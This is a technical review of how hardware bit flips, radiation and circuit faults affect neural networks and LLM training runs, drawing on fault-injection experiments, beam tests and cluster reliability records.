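Many memories store extra check bits, called an error-correcting code, which let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. Researchers disagree on whether an injection experiment should assume this protection. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, assumes it and injects errors only into calculations. It concentrates them in the higher bits, where errors tend to occur when a circuit doesn't finish in time. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* instead flips several bits at once in the weights, as if the accelerator's on-chip memory had no such protection. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, argue that small battery-powered devices often lack the energy and chip area for strong codes. Results on weight flips therefore apply mainly to such devices and to errors that the code fails to catch.

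Most experiments also flip each bit independently. Bacellar and colleagues, who do this themselves, point out that a broken line in a memory chip corrupts many neighbouring bits together. The combined error can then be larger than the error from independent flips.

These experiments also leave out everything in a deployed model apart from its weights and activations. In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei (2024) compiled a digit classifier for a commercial accelerator, the AMD-Xilinx DPU. They flipped each of the compiled file's roughly 47,000 bits in turn and ran every damaged version on the real device. About 64% of the flips had no effect on accuracy and 15% had a minor one. Another 4.5% reduced accuracy severely, 8.7% made the program fail and 8.1% froze the whole system. Only 0.33% of the bits in the weights and biases (the added constants) had severe effects, compared with 22%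 to 35% of the bits in the instructions for the three layers.

These percentages don't carry over to large networks. Weights and biases made up a tenth of this 5.8-kilobyte file, but they make up nearly all of the file for a network with 26 million weights, so nearly every random flip there hits one.

### Bit position and number format

Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers and made 3,000 random bit flips in each of its hardware components, one flip per run. Flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the changed predictions. Sign and fraction flips rarely changed a prediction. In the high exponent bits, flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, as the arithmetic of the number formats suggests.

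The overall chance that one random error changes the output was small. The account by Li and colleagues collects estimates from their own work and later studies, including these:

| Network and task | Number format | Location of the error | Chance that the output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, everyday images | FP32 | storage cells in the accelerator | 1.62% |
| NiN, everyday images | FP16 | storage cells in the accelerator | 0.28% |
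| AlexNet, everyday images | FP32 | storage cells in the accelerator | 0.38% |
| AlexNet, everyday images | FP16 | storage cells in the accelerator | 0.32% |
| VGG16, everyday images | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 1.04% |
| ResNet-50, everyday images | INT8 | neuron output | 0.25% |
| VGG19, everyday images | INT8 | neuron output | 0.15% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 0.10% |

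The rows come from studies with different error models, so the safest comparisons are between formats for the same network. Moving from FP32 to FP16 cut the failure rate of NiN by a factor of almost six but barely changed that of AlexNet. The range of a format matters more than its length. Li and colleagues found a 260-fold difference between two 32-bit formats, one with 21 bits above the binary point and one with 5. (Their summary calls these floating-point formats, but the only formats they list with these divisions are fixed-point.)

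Hong and colleagues found that in most of the 19 image classifiers they examined, between 40% and 50% of the FP32 weights had at least one bit whose flip removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. The share is close to one half because the damage usually depends on the weight's sign. Flipping the top exponent bit makes a typical weight enormous. If the weight is positive, the neuron's sum also becomes enormous and passes through the ReLU, whereas a negative weight makes the sum hugely negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is usually harmless. When Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%. Using a ReLU that also caps values at 6 reduced the share in AlexNet from 47% to 3%.

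Bacellar and colleagues compared formats at equal bit error rates, with about 100 random trials per measurement, on small networks for digits, clothing images, spoken keywords and machine sounds. Floating-point networks collapsed at a rate of about $10^{-5}$, while networks with weights of only −1 and 1 stayed usable up to about $10^{-3}$. The floating-point figure is about what one would expect, because at this rate an average copy of their standard digit network, which has some 203,000 weights, has two flipped top exponent bits, and one of the two weights is probably positive.

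They report that resilience rises steadily as the number of bits per weight falls, and they derive a formula to explain it. For a $B$-bit integer weight with a low bit error rate $p$, the expected squared error is about

$$p\,\frac{4^B - 1}{3}$$

in squared steps of the format, which is 21,845$p$ for 8 bits and 85$p$ for 4 bits. However, a 4-bit format has much larger steps. If both formats must represent the same largest weight $R$, the expected squared error is about $1.35\,pR^2$ with 8 bits and $1.73\,pR^2$ with 4. The formula therefore explains why integers are safer than floating-point numbers, whose errors have no comparable limit, but it doesn't explain an advantage of 4 bits over 8.

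Integer formats are vulnerable to errors in the scale factor that each layer usually uses to convert its large sums back to 8-bit values, because such an error affects the whole layer. In an example from Gongye and Fei, a scale factor of 134 becomes 6 when its top bit flips. The layer divides its sums by this number, so its outputs become 22 times too large, and most of them reach one of the two limits of the 8-bit range. For more than half of the layers in an 8-bit ResNet-18, flipping the top bit of that layer's scale factor reduced the network's accuracy to chance among 1,000 classes. Random flips seldom hit these shared values, which make up about one bit in 200,000 in a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an 8-bit offset.

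Converting a network to 8-bit integers barely reduces its accuracy in the absence of faults. The U-Net's overall score for the overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 94.67% to 94.44%. In the digit classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, lower-precision weights reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to 1% or 2%. Such a large gain in tolerance of random flips rarely comes with so little loss of accuracy. Going further does reduce accuracy. Bacellar and colleagues left out integer weights without scale factors, which looked better in theory, because the resulting networks were not accurate enough even without errors. On spoken keywords, their network with one-bit weights was also slightly less accurate than the FP32 version without errors in either.

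### Layers and normalization

The effect of a flip in the last layer is easy to trace because no layer comes after it. The U-Net's last layer has six biases, one per class, all smaller than 1 in magnitude, while the scores range from about −7 to 12. Flipping the sign of a bias therefore rarely changes which class scores highest. Flipping the top exponent bit of a negative bias makes it so negative that its class is never chosen, so every pixel previously assigned to that class changes. If the bias is positive, its class is always chosen and all the other pixels change. From the share of pixels in each class, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues predicted that a top-exponent flip in a random bias would change 37% of the pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

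The most fragile numbers in the U-Net were the multipliers in its batch normalization layers. These layers rescale each channel (the output of one filter) with constants from training, then multiply the entire channel by one of these multipliers. Many of the multipliers lay between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives "not a number", which spreads through every later calculation that uses it and corrupts the whole output. A smaller multiplier such as 0.1 becomes about $10^{37}$, and the layer's other constants usually push the result to infinity.

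Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that normalization helped. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, flips in early layers changed the prediction less often than flips in later layers, which they attribute to local response normalization. NiN has no normalization, and its failure rate was roughly the same in every layer. Local response normalization divides each activation by a quantity computed from neighbouring activations on the current input, so a huge wrong value also increases the divisor. Batch normalization uses fixed constants after training, so it doesn't correct a huge wrong value in this way. Hong and colleagues also found that batch normalization gave no protection against huge errors.

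It is hard to generalize about which layers need protection most. Later layers were more sensitive in AlexNet, but layers near the input were more sensitive when Gongye and Fei flipped bits in scale factors. The kind of number that changes seems to matter at least as much as its depth in the network.

### Width, depth and pruning

How fragile a larger network looks depends on whether the experiment fixes the number of flips or the bit error rate. Hong and colleagues compared two digit classifiers, one with four times as many weights as the other. Almost exactly half of the weights in each were vulnerable, so a single random flip was about equally dangerous in both. But at the same bit error rate, the larger network would receive four times as many flips.

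Bacellar and colleagues compared networks at the same bit error rate. At $10^{-5}$, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. They attribute this to weight errors that push in the same direction and add up in wide layers. The number of flips may be a simpler explanation for much of the difference. At this rate, an average of eight top exponent bits flip among the wide network's about 813,000 weights, compared with 0.5 in the narrow network. Deeper networks also did worse, and they too have more weights to corrupt.

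Pruning, which removes the less important parts of a trained network, leads to a similar disagreement. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99% of the U-Net's parameters with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The pruned network was more sensitive to each flip, probably because it had fewer irrelevant weights to absorb errors. But at a given bit error rate, it would have a hundredth as many flips. Pruning therefore reduces the expected damage unless the average flip is at least a hundred times as harmful as before.

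Bacellar and colleagues compared sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, with dense networks of the same storage size. Networks with at least 90% zero weights consistently withstood higher bit error rates than the dense ones, so storing fewer bits can't be the whole explanation for their robustness. In their analysis, a sparse neuron is safer because it adds up fewer terms that could be wrong.

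### Networks made of lookup tables

Bacellar and colleagues argue that networks tolerate bit flips best when they have no numerical weights. They tested a design in which each neuron is a small lookup table. A few binary inputs form an address, and the neuron outputs the bit stored there. A neuron with six inputs has a table of 64 entries. In the last layer, each table is assigned to a class. The network counts the ones that each class's tables output and predicts the class with the highest count.

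A flip in one table entry affects only the one input pattern in 64 that leads to that address. The output is then wrong by one bit, which counts as a single vote and seldom changes the result. By contrast, a wrong weight in an ordinary neuron affects every input for which the corresponding activation isn't zero, and the error can be almost any size.

At a bit error rate of $10^{-3}$, FP32 and FP16 networks lost about 62% accuracy on average, while the lookup networks lost practically none. The lookup networks lost 2% with one bit in ten wrong and 8% with one in five wrong. Their accuracy fell to chance only when half of all bits were wrong, at which point the tables contain no information.

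Accuracy partly recovered when nearly all the bits were wrong, but only in networks with an even number of layers. If every stored bit is inverted, the first layer outputs the opposite of each correct value, so the second layer looks up the opposite address. Trained tables often store opposite bits at opposite addresses, and inverting the stored bit then restores the right answer. No usable memory has such a high error rate, but the recovery supports the paper's account of how errors pass through these networks.

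Nobody has yet shown that large image networks or Transformers, the design behind current language models, can be built entirely from lookup tables, as Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests cover only errors in the stored tables, but a device also needs working circuits to read the tables and count the votes.

### Weight and activation flips in language models

A weight error persists beyond the current input, so the natural measure of its effect on an image classifier is accuracy over the whole test set, which Hong and colleagues used. For an activation flip, the natural measure is the probability that the flip changes the classifier's answer for the current image, as in most rows of the table above.

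The timing of the flip also matters in a language model, because an activation error can carry over into later tokens. Huang and colleagues ran three openly available models on 13 tasks and flipped bits at different stages of each run. Errors did the most harm while the model processed the prompt (prefill) and while it generated the first token. The whole answer depends on these two stages, whereas an error near the end can affect only the few tokens that remain.

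Weight flips can affect every token directly, which probably explains why they did more damage than activation flips in the programming tests described earlier.

A Transformer repeatedly expands its list of activations and then reduces it again. Huang and colleagues found that the expanding layers weakened errors and the reducing layers amplified them. One likely reason is that a single wrong value is a smaller part of a longer list. Errors in early parts of the model sometimes disappeared before reaching the output. The same happened in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

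These experiments used the highest-scoring token at every step. A deployed model that chooses tokens partly at random could respond differently to a small error, because a slight shift in the probabilities may change which token it picks even when the highest-scoring token stays the same.

### Flips chosen to do the most damage

The experiments with random flips measure average damage. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, looked instead for the flips that would lower a network's accuracy most. They tested a ResNet-18, whose 8-bit weights occupy 93 million bits, on photographs from 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by 0.6%, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

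Random errors partly cancel because they push the scores in different directions, while chosen errors can all push the same way. Random sampling would practically never find such a set of chosen errors, because there are about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million.

Storing weights in fewer bits gave little protection against deliberately chosen bit flips. Rakin and colleagues repeated the search five times on each of several smaller networks that sort images into ten classes. With 8-bit weights, between 6 and 31 flips were enough to reduce accuracy from above 92% to below 11%. Switching to 4-bit weights changed the median number of flips needed by at most four in any network, and in one it made the attack easier.

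These studies simulated their bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first bit flips on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory through Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory cells by software alone. For graphics processors, this weakens the objection that nobody can flip chosen bits in a real machine, because it shows that the harmful flips in the simulations are physically possible on hardware that people use to run networks. The flips reduced the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%, though this is the worst reported case and a poor guide to typical damage.

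### Natural tolerance and single-flip failure

Li and colleagues describe image networks as "naturally highly resilient" but also warn that a single fault can cause a safety violation. Both statements can be true of the same network. In the FP32 version of ResNet-50, Hong and colleagues found that 48% of sampled weights were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, so the chance of such a failure is about 0.48/32, or 1.5%, and slightly higher if other bits can also cause it. About 98% of random flips therefore do little harm, even though nearly half the weights contain a bit whose flip can seriously damage the network.

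The risk per device can also be significant when the risk per flip is low. At a bit error rate of $10^{-8}$, a ResNet-50 has an average of 0.12 of these harmful flips, so about one copy in nine has at least one. This fits the earlier observation that most copies stay accurate at this rate while a few collapse.

Some reports of natural tolerance are based on milder errors. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Random flips across all bit positions of FP32 weights would be very unlikely to produce this result, because about 80 of the 2,600 flips would hit the top exponent bit, so the errors in that study were presumably much smaller.

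The claim that networks naturally tolerate bit flips is stronger for 8-bit weights, because even the worst flip can change a weight by only a limited amount. The claim is still about the average effect of a flip, which is a suitable measure for cosmic rays because they strike regardless of the network's weights, provided that the scale factors and program code are protected separately. The average gives no assurance against an attacker who selects which bits to flip, as the 13 chosen flips demonstrate.

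A safety engineer may also need to know which single bit flip does the most harm, even when nobody is attacking. Li and colleagues describe a tool for this called BinFI. Because a larger error usually does at least as much harm as a smaller one, BinFI can use binary search to find the point at which errors become critical, without testing every bit. In their evaluation, it found 99.56% of the critical bits with much less computation than random injection. However, BinFI considers only one flip at a time, and no exhaustive search can rule out a harmful combination of 13 flips.

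## Faults in accelerator circuits and tests on physical chips

Most software experiments corrupt one number at a time. But an accelerator reuses each circuit for many neurons, so one fault can corrupt many numbers during a single inference (one run of the network on one input). Researchers find out how many numbers are corrupted, and how often, by simulating the chip's circuits, altering the circuits of a real chip, or putting the chip in a particle beam.

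### One stuck bit in a grid of multipliers

The grid of multiply-accumulators in a TPU is a systolic array, in which each processing element passes data to its neighbours. In a common design, every element keeps one weight while activations move left to right and sums move top to bottom. Each column therefore computes the sum for one neuron.

Suppose a 3-by-3 array computes three neurons for two inputs:

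$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\4&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&1&2\\2&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&5&6\\4&9&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the first matrix is an input, and each column of the second holds one neuron's weights. Now let the bit worth 4 be stuck at 1 somewhere in the top-left processing element. The damage depends on where in the element the bit is:

| Location of the stuck bit | Outputs for the first input | Outputs for the second input |
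|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3, 5, 6 | 4, 9, 6 |
| Link to the element on the right | 3, 13, 10 | 4, 9, 6 |
| Weight register | 7, 5, 6 | 20, 9, 6 |
| Link to the element below | 7, 5, 6 | 4, 9, 6 |

For the first input, the fault in the right-hand link changes the first activation from 1 to 5 before it reaches the second and third columns, so two of the three neurons give wrong outputs. The second input is unaffected because its first activation is 4, in which this bit is already 1. In the weight register, the fault changes the weight from 1 to 5, and the first neuron's output is wrong for both inputs. In the downward link, the fault raises the first neuron's partial sum from 1 to 5 for the first input, but the partial sum for the second input is already 4 and does not change.

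A real layer is usually larger than the array, so the accelerator cuts the layer's weight table into tiles and processes them in turn on the same elements. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons needs 64 tiles on a 128-by-128 array. One stuck weight register then affects 64 weights, which belong to eight neurons. A stuck bit in the link between a leftmost element and its right-hand neighbor can affect 1,016 of the 1,024 neurons. A software experiment that corrupts a single weight does not reproduce this repetition across tiles.

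Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, simulated such faults in arrays from 8-by-8 to 256-by-256 elements, running four image classifiers in three floating-point formats. Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most damage. Exponent bits stuck at 0 mostly had a negligible effect, which the researchers attribute to the top exponent bits of normalized values already being 0. Stuck fraction bits increased the error by less than 1% on average, except in downward links, where the fault alters the accumulated sum. A sign bit stuck at 0 in a right-hand link has no effect after a ReLU, because the activations are never negative. Software injection gives similar results for which bits matter.

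### Faults in control logic

Some of an accelerator's circuits control where numbers go and when. A fault in these circuits can ruin the result even if every multiplier works, because the chip multiplies the wrong numbers or stores the answers in the wrong place.

A GPU runs its program in groups of 32 threads, called warps, and divides a large matrix product into tiles that it distributes among its processors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that one fault in the scheduler can affect all 32 threads of a warp. If a thread goes to the wrong processor, or some threads fail to wait for the others, a whole block of the output is likely to be wrong. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) describes how one broken multiply-add unit can also corrupt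 the results of several threads in a tile and produce a similar pattern of errors in every other tile its processor handles.

*Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars?* (Rech, 2022) reports beam tests in which 43% of the errors in convolutions (the main operation in image networks) on a GPU changed a single output value, 45% changed a rectangular block, and 12% changed several values in one row or column. On a TPU, 64% changed a single value, 11% a block, and 6% several in one row or column, while 19% were scattered. Of the wrong values on the TPU, 91% were off by exactly one step of the 8-bit format, whereas a random bit flip in an 8-bit number causes an error that small only one time in eight. Software injection can therefore overestimate the size of each error and underestimate the number of wrong values.

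Control faults can also keep the program from finishing, for instance by trapping it in an endless loop. This is easier to handle than a wrong answer because the rest of the system can detect it and restart the chip, although a restart may take too long in a car.

### Simulating the circuit

A circuit simulation can follow a fault from its origin. The most detailed kind models individual logic gates, as *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) did for a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. A less detailed kind, register-transfer simulation, models how the contents of flip-flops (one-bit storage cells inside the logic) change at every clock cycle. Even this is so slow that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate testing one matrix-multiplication program on a GPU would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

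Smaller accelerators are easier to test. For *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) had access to the design of a commercial accelerator for small devices. They tested versions with 32, 64, 128 and 256 multipliers on two image classifiers and a speech recognizer. For each network they injected more than two million faults, each flipping the value of one flip-flop at one clock cycle. They assumed that error-correcting codes protect the chip's memories.

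To turn these trials into a failure rate, they add up the contributions of all possible faults:

$$\text{silent errors per inference} \approx \sum_i P_i\, S_i$$

Here $i$ stands for one flip-flop at one clock cycle, $P_i$ is the probability that radiation flips it, and $S_i$ is the probability that the flip changes the network's answer. $P_i$ comes from measurements of how often flip-flops fail.

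Engineers state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. ASIL-D, the strictest level of the ISO 26262 standard for cars, requires the whole chip to stay below 10 FIT. If a million cars each drove 400 hours a year with a chip at this limit, about four chips would fail per year.

Tyagi and colleagues report that all four versions of the Ethos-U55 miss this standard, although they meet the less strict ASIL-B and ASIL-C. The accelerator may use only part of the 10 FIT, in proportion to its share of the chip's area, which they put at 12% to 27%. (They state the resulting limits as 0.12 to 0.27 FIT. The correct figures are 1.2 to 2.7, which also match the limits per inference that they use.)

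The paper's conclusion assumes that an inference takes 0.3 milliseconds. That looks too short for ResNet-18, one of the networks tested, which needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for a standard image. Even 256 multipliers running at 1 GHz would need about 7 milliseconds. A longer inference allows a proportionally higher error rate per inference, so the limit for this network may be more than twenty times too strict.

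The comparison between parts of the chip doesn't depend on that assumption. The most vulnerable part was the unit that directs data to and from the multipliers. The unit that applies activation functions has almost the same area but was far less vulnerable, probably because those functions and the rest of the network absorb many of its errors. Faults in the clock and power unit caused crashes but no silent errors. Silent errors became more frequent as the number of multipliers grew. Moving the design from 16-nanometre to 7-nanometre manufacturing reduced the rate by a factor of 3.3 on average, because the smaller flip-flops flip less often.

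### Altering the circuit of a real chip

Researchers can introduce circuit faults in some chips without simulation. One such chip is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose configuration memory specifies what each logic block does and how the blocks connect. A flipped bit in that memory can change the circuit until the system reloads the memory, so the result resembles a permanent fault even if a passing particle caused it.

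Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, used this method on AMD's DPU, the accelerator whose program files Gongye and Fei had corrupted. They flipped 5,000 configuration bits, one at a time, for each of fourteen image classifiers, and ran 500 images after every flip. They then injected 5,000 weight faults and 5,000 activation faults per network in ordinary software. The average outcomes, as percentages of injected faults, were:

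| Injected fault | No effect | Only confidence changes | Up to 10% of answers change | More than 10% of answers change | Chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration bit on the chip | 86.07 | 0.28 | 5.92 | 6.61 | 1.12 |
| Weight bit flipped in software | 0.13 | 50.14 | 24.51 | 25.22 | 0 |
| Activation bit stuck at 1 in software | 22.76 | 58.02 | 12.68 | 6.54 | 0 |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults, but this depends on which faults are counted. Among all injected faults, weight flips in software were 3.8 times as likely as hardware faults to change more than 10% of the answers. Among faults with any visible effect, however, about 47% of hardware faults changed more than 10% of the answers, compared with 25% of weight faults and 8% of activation faults. Much of the difference between the two comparisons arises because many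 configuration bits control nothing that the accelerator uses.

The comparison is also weakened by a difference in number format, since the DPU used 8-bit integers and the software experiments used 32-bit floating-point numbers. In addition, the 25% figure for weight flips is surprisingly high, because the results of Hong and colleagues imply about 1.5% for ResNet-50 by a similar criterion. One possible reason is that the software seems to choose a table of weights first and then a value within it, so small tables, such as those in the fragile normalization layers, would receive as many flips as large ones. This probably explains only part of the gap.

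A more convincing difference is that hardware faults produced similar patterns in all fourteen networks, while the effects of software faults varied widely between networks. An engineer who used software fault injection to choose the most fault-tolerant network might therefore gain little on this accelerator.

### Memory below its rated voltage

Random flips in software are a much better model of memory that runs at too low a voltage. Designers may lower the voltage to save energy, because the energy needed to switch a circuit is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Small manufacturing differences make some memory cells weaker than others, and the weakest cells fail first as the voltage drops.

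In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) measured errors in 32 memory arrays, about a million bits in total, made with 14-nanometre technology. Below the lowest voltage at which the arrays worked without errors, the bit error rate rose exponentially as the voltage fell. Memory for a network that tolerates a 1% bit error rate could use roughly 30% less energy. If energy scales with the square of voltage, this corresponds to a voltage about 16% lower.

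At that rate, 7.7% of 8-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit. Common error-correcting codes can repair one wrong bit in a 64-bit word, but 13.5% of words would have two or more. In the tests by Bacellar and colleagues, floating-point networks collapsed at error rates a thousand times lower.

The same cells tend to stay faulty over time, and a cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at lower voltages too. The same weights therefore stay wrong as long as they occupy those cells. Each chip has its own pattern of weak cells. On one chip the errors were scattered almost independently, as researchers assume when they inject faults in software, while on another they clustered along columns.

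Heat and ageing also weaken circuits, but there is less direct evidence of how they affect neural networks. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* names ageing as a cause of permanent faults in chips made at 7 nanometres and below, but it models the resulting errors in software and does not measure how quickly chips wear out.

### Chips in neutron beams

Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre at sea level every hour. A neutron that hits a chip can flip a stored bit or cause a brief pulse in the logic. Waiting for natural errors takes too long, but a laboratory can use a particle beam to produce errors faster. Without a beam, it would on average have to run 11,400 chips for a year to see one failure at a rate of 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours of operation).

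Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran image networks on two NVIDIA GPUs, the older K40 and the V100, in neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, roughly a billion times the natural rate. The researchers compared each output with the correct one, and automatic monitors restarted the program or the computer whenever it stopped responding. Fewer than one run in a thousand had an error, so two particles rarely contributed to the same wrong result.

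Crashes were more frequent than silent errors in every configuration. Many silent errors changed the final scores slightly but left the detected objects the same. For YOLOv3, an object detector, 21% of silent errors in FP16 and 27% in FP32 changed what the network detected. This share can be much lower on an easy task. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) reports a neutron test of a small processor. A classifier of handwritten digits had 3.2 times the average silent-error rate of the five programs tested, but 96.12% of its silent errors were tolerable.

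Error-correcting codes gave the GPUs limited protection, because they repair flips in memory, which the networks often tolerate anyway, but not faults in the scheduler or the arithmetic units. On the K40 with the codes off, 8% of silent errors changed the detection for YOLOv1, an older version of the detector. With the codes on, 61% did. For Faster R-CNN, another detector, the share rose from 5% to 25%. The codes also increased crashes by up to 30%, because the GPU stops the program when it finds a double error, which it cannot repair.

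The study also reports that the codes reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22%. Taken literally, this would mean that the codes made harmful errors several times more frequent, but nothing about how they work explains such an effect. Either the counts were small or the percentages contain a mistake, so the figures are weak evidence about the absolute rate of harmful errors.

The same researchers then tried to reproduce the beam results for YOLOv3 in software, comparing single bit flips with larger errors, such as random values in all 32 threads of a warp. A mixture of four error types gave a share of harmful errors close to the beam's. Single bit flips alone gave a share 3.53 times lower in FP16 and 8.66 times lower in FP32. This is the clearest measurement of how far software injection can underestimate harmful errors. However, the match with the beam is partly a result of the test design,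 because the researchers chose images on which the beam had already caused harmful errors and had no direct measurement of how often each of the four error types occurs in the chip.

### From a beam test to a failure rate in use

A beam test gives a cross-section, $\sigma$, which is the number of errors divided by the number of particles per square centimetre. It acts like the area of a target, in that a chip with twice the cross-section fails twice as often in the same beam. Multiplying it by the natural flux $\Phi$, in particles per square centimetre per hour, gives the expected rate in use:

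$$\text{FIT} = \sigma \times \Phi \times 10^9$$

Published studies often leave out the numbers needed for this step. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues give only relative rates, to protect business-sensitive information, and *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) also gives only relative rates for its GPU tests.

Google has published absolute figures for its Trillium TPU, which it tested for possible use in satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, exposed the chip to a 67 MeV proton beam while it ran several programs, including a Transformer. They found about one silent data corruption per 17 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. Since 1 rad in this beam corresponds to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, the cross-section is

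$$\sigma = \frac{1}{17 \times 7.9 \times 10^6} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{cm}^2$$

At sea level, with 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the expected rate is

$$7.4 \times 10^{-9} \times 13 \times 10^9 \approx 97\ \text{FIT}$$

One chip would suffer a silent corruption about once in 1,200 years. The rate ranges from about 80 to 115 FIT (failures per billion hours) depending on the program. These estimates assume that natural neutrons do as much damage as the protons in the test.

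This is roughly ten times the automotive limit, although Trillium is a data-centre chip and was not designed to meet it. The limit applies to failures, and not every corrupted output is a failure. If 27% of the corruptions changed the answer, as for YOLOv3 in FP32, the rate would be 26 FIT, which is still above the limit. At 3.9%, the share for the digit classifier, it would be about 4 FIT. These figures exclude crashes and memory errors. The same calculation gives about 37 FIT for memory errors that the chip detected but could not correct, and 0.3 FIT for system-level crashes.

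Silent errors were far more common than crashes on the TPU, the opposite of the result for GPUs. One likely reason is that Google tested the host computer separately, while many GPU crashes seem to arise when the GPU and its host exchange data.

Radiation is much stronger in orbit. Google expects a shielded satellite to receive about 150 rad a year, which would cause nearly nine silent corruptions per chip per year, or about a million FIT. At one inference per second, this is about one corruption in three million inferences. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this rate probably acceptable for running a trained network, but say its effect on training needs more study. Permanent damage looks less worrying, because the chip's memory first behaved irregularly after 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad expected in five years. One chip kept working on all other tests up to 15,000 rad.

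Even the sea-level rate matters when many chips work on the same task. By this estimate, natural radiation alone would cause about one silent corruption every six weeks across 10,000 chips.

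## Hardware errors in large training runs

Training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks, and every step depends on all of them. Operators keep good records of faults that stop the job, but they know much less about faults that silently change its result.

### Interruptions that stop the job

The best-known record covers 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected ones, and the GPUs' memory caused 72. The article gives the faulty GPUs' share as 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35%. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computer reliability, also lists 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches or cables. Only three incidents needed significant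 manual work, and the job was running about 90% of the time.

Later papers, including *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), report that this run had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure seems to come from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance and software bugs. The unexpected interruptions alone came every 3.1 hours, or once per 51,000 GPU-hours.

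*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. While the cluster trained the model Muse Wonder, interruptions came about once per 47,000 GPU-hours, and later changes lengthened the interval to more than 54,000. ServerNews, citing The Register, says that the cluster at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs and that, a year later, it had about 11. The table converts all these figures to the same two units.

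| Record | GPU-hours per interruption | Interruptions per day on 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unexpected interruptions only | 51,000 | 3.8 |
| Prometheus at first | 190 | 1,000 |
| Prometheus a year later | 17,500 | 11 |
| Prometheus, training Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 4.1 |
| Prometheus after later changes | 54,000 | 3.6 |
| Meta's target | about 100,000 | 2 |

The figure of 11 a day doesn't match the 47,000 GPU-hours that Lee and colleagues report, perhaps because the two cover different periods or count different events. Either way, the newer cluster doesn't look clearly more reliable per GPU than the one that trained Llama 3, although it improved greatly after its own troubled start.

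The newer hardware is also harder to keep running. It links 72 GPUs so closely that they work as one, compared with eight in the H100 generation, and at first a single failure could stop the whole rack. Meta now runs 64 of the 72 and keeps eight as spares. It also trains several copies of the model side by side on different data, so that the others can continue when one fails. Lee and colleagues report that, with these measures, goodput (the share of computing time that goes into useful training) was above 85% in the main phase of training. If that share counts only the 64 working GPUs, the figure for all 72 is about 76%.

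### Silent errors in the records

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days on average. The paper also cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption every week or two during the training of its Gemini models.

ByteDance has looked for such errors more systematically. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a monitor called AEGIS that checks selected calculations during training and repeats suspicious ones when the GPU would otherwise be idle. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At this rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one incident every eight days, about five times as often as the estimate for natural radiation on Google's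 TPU.

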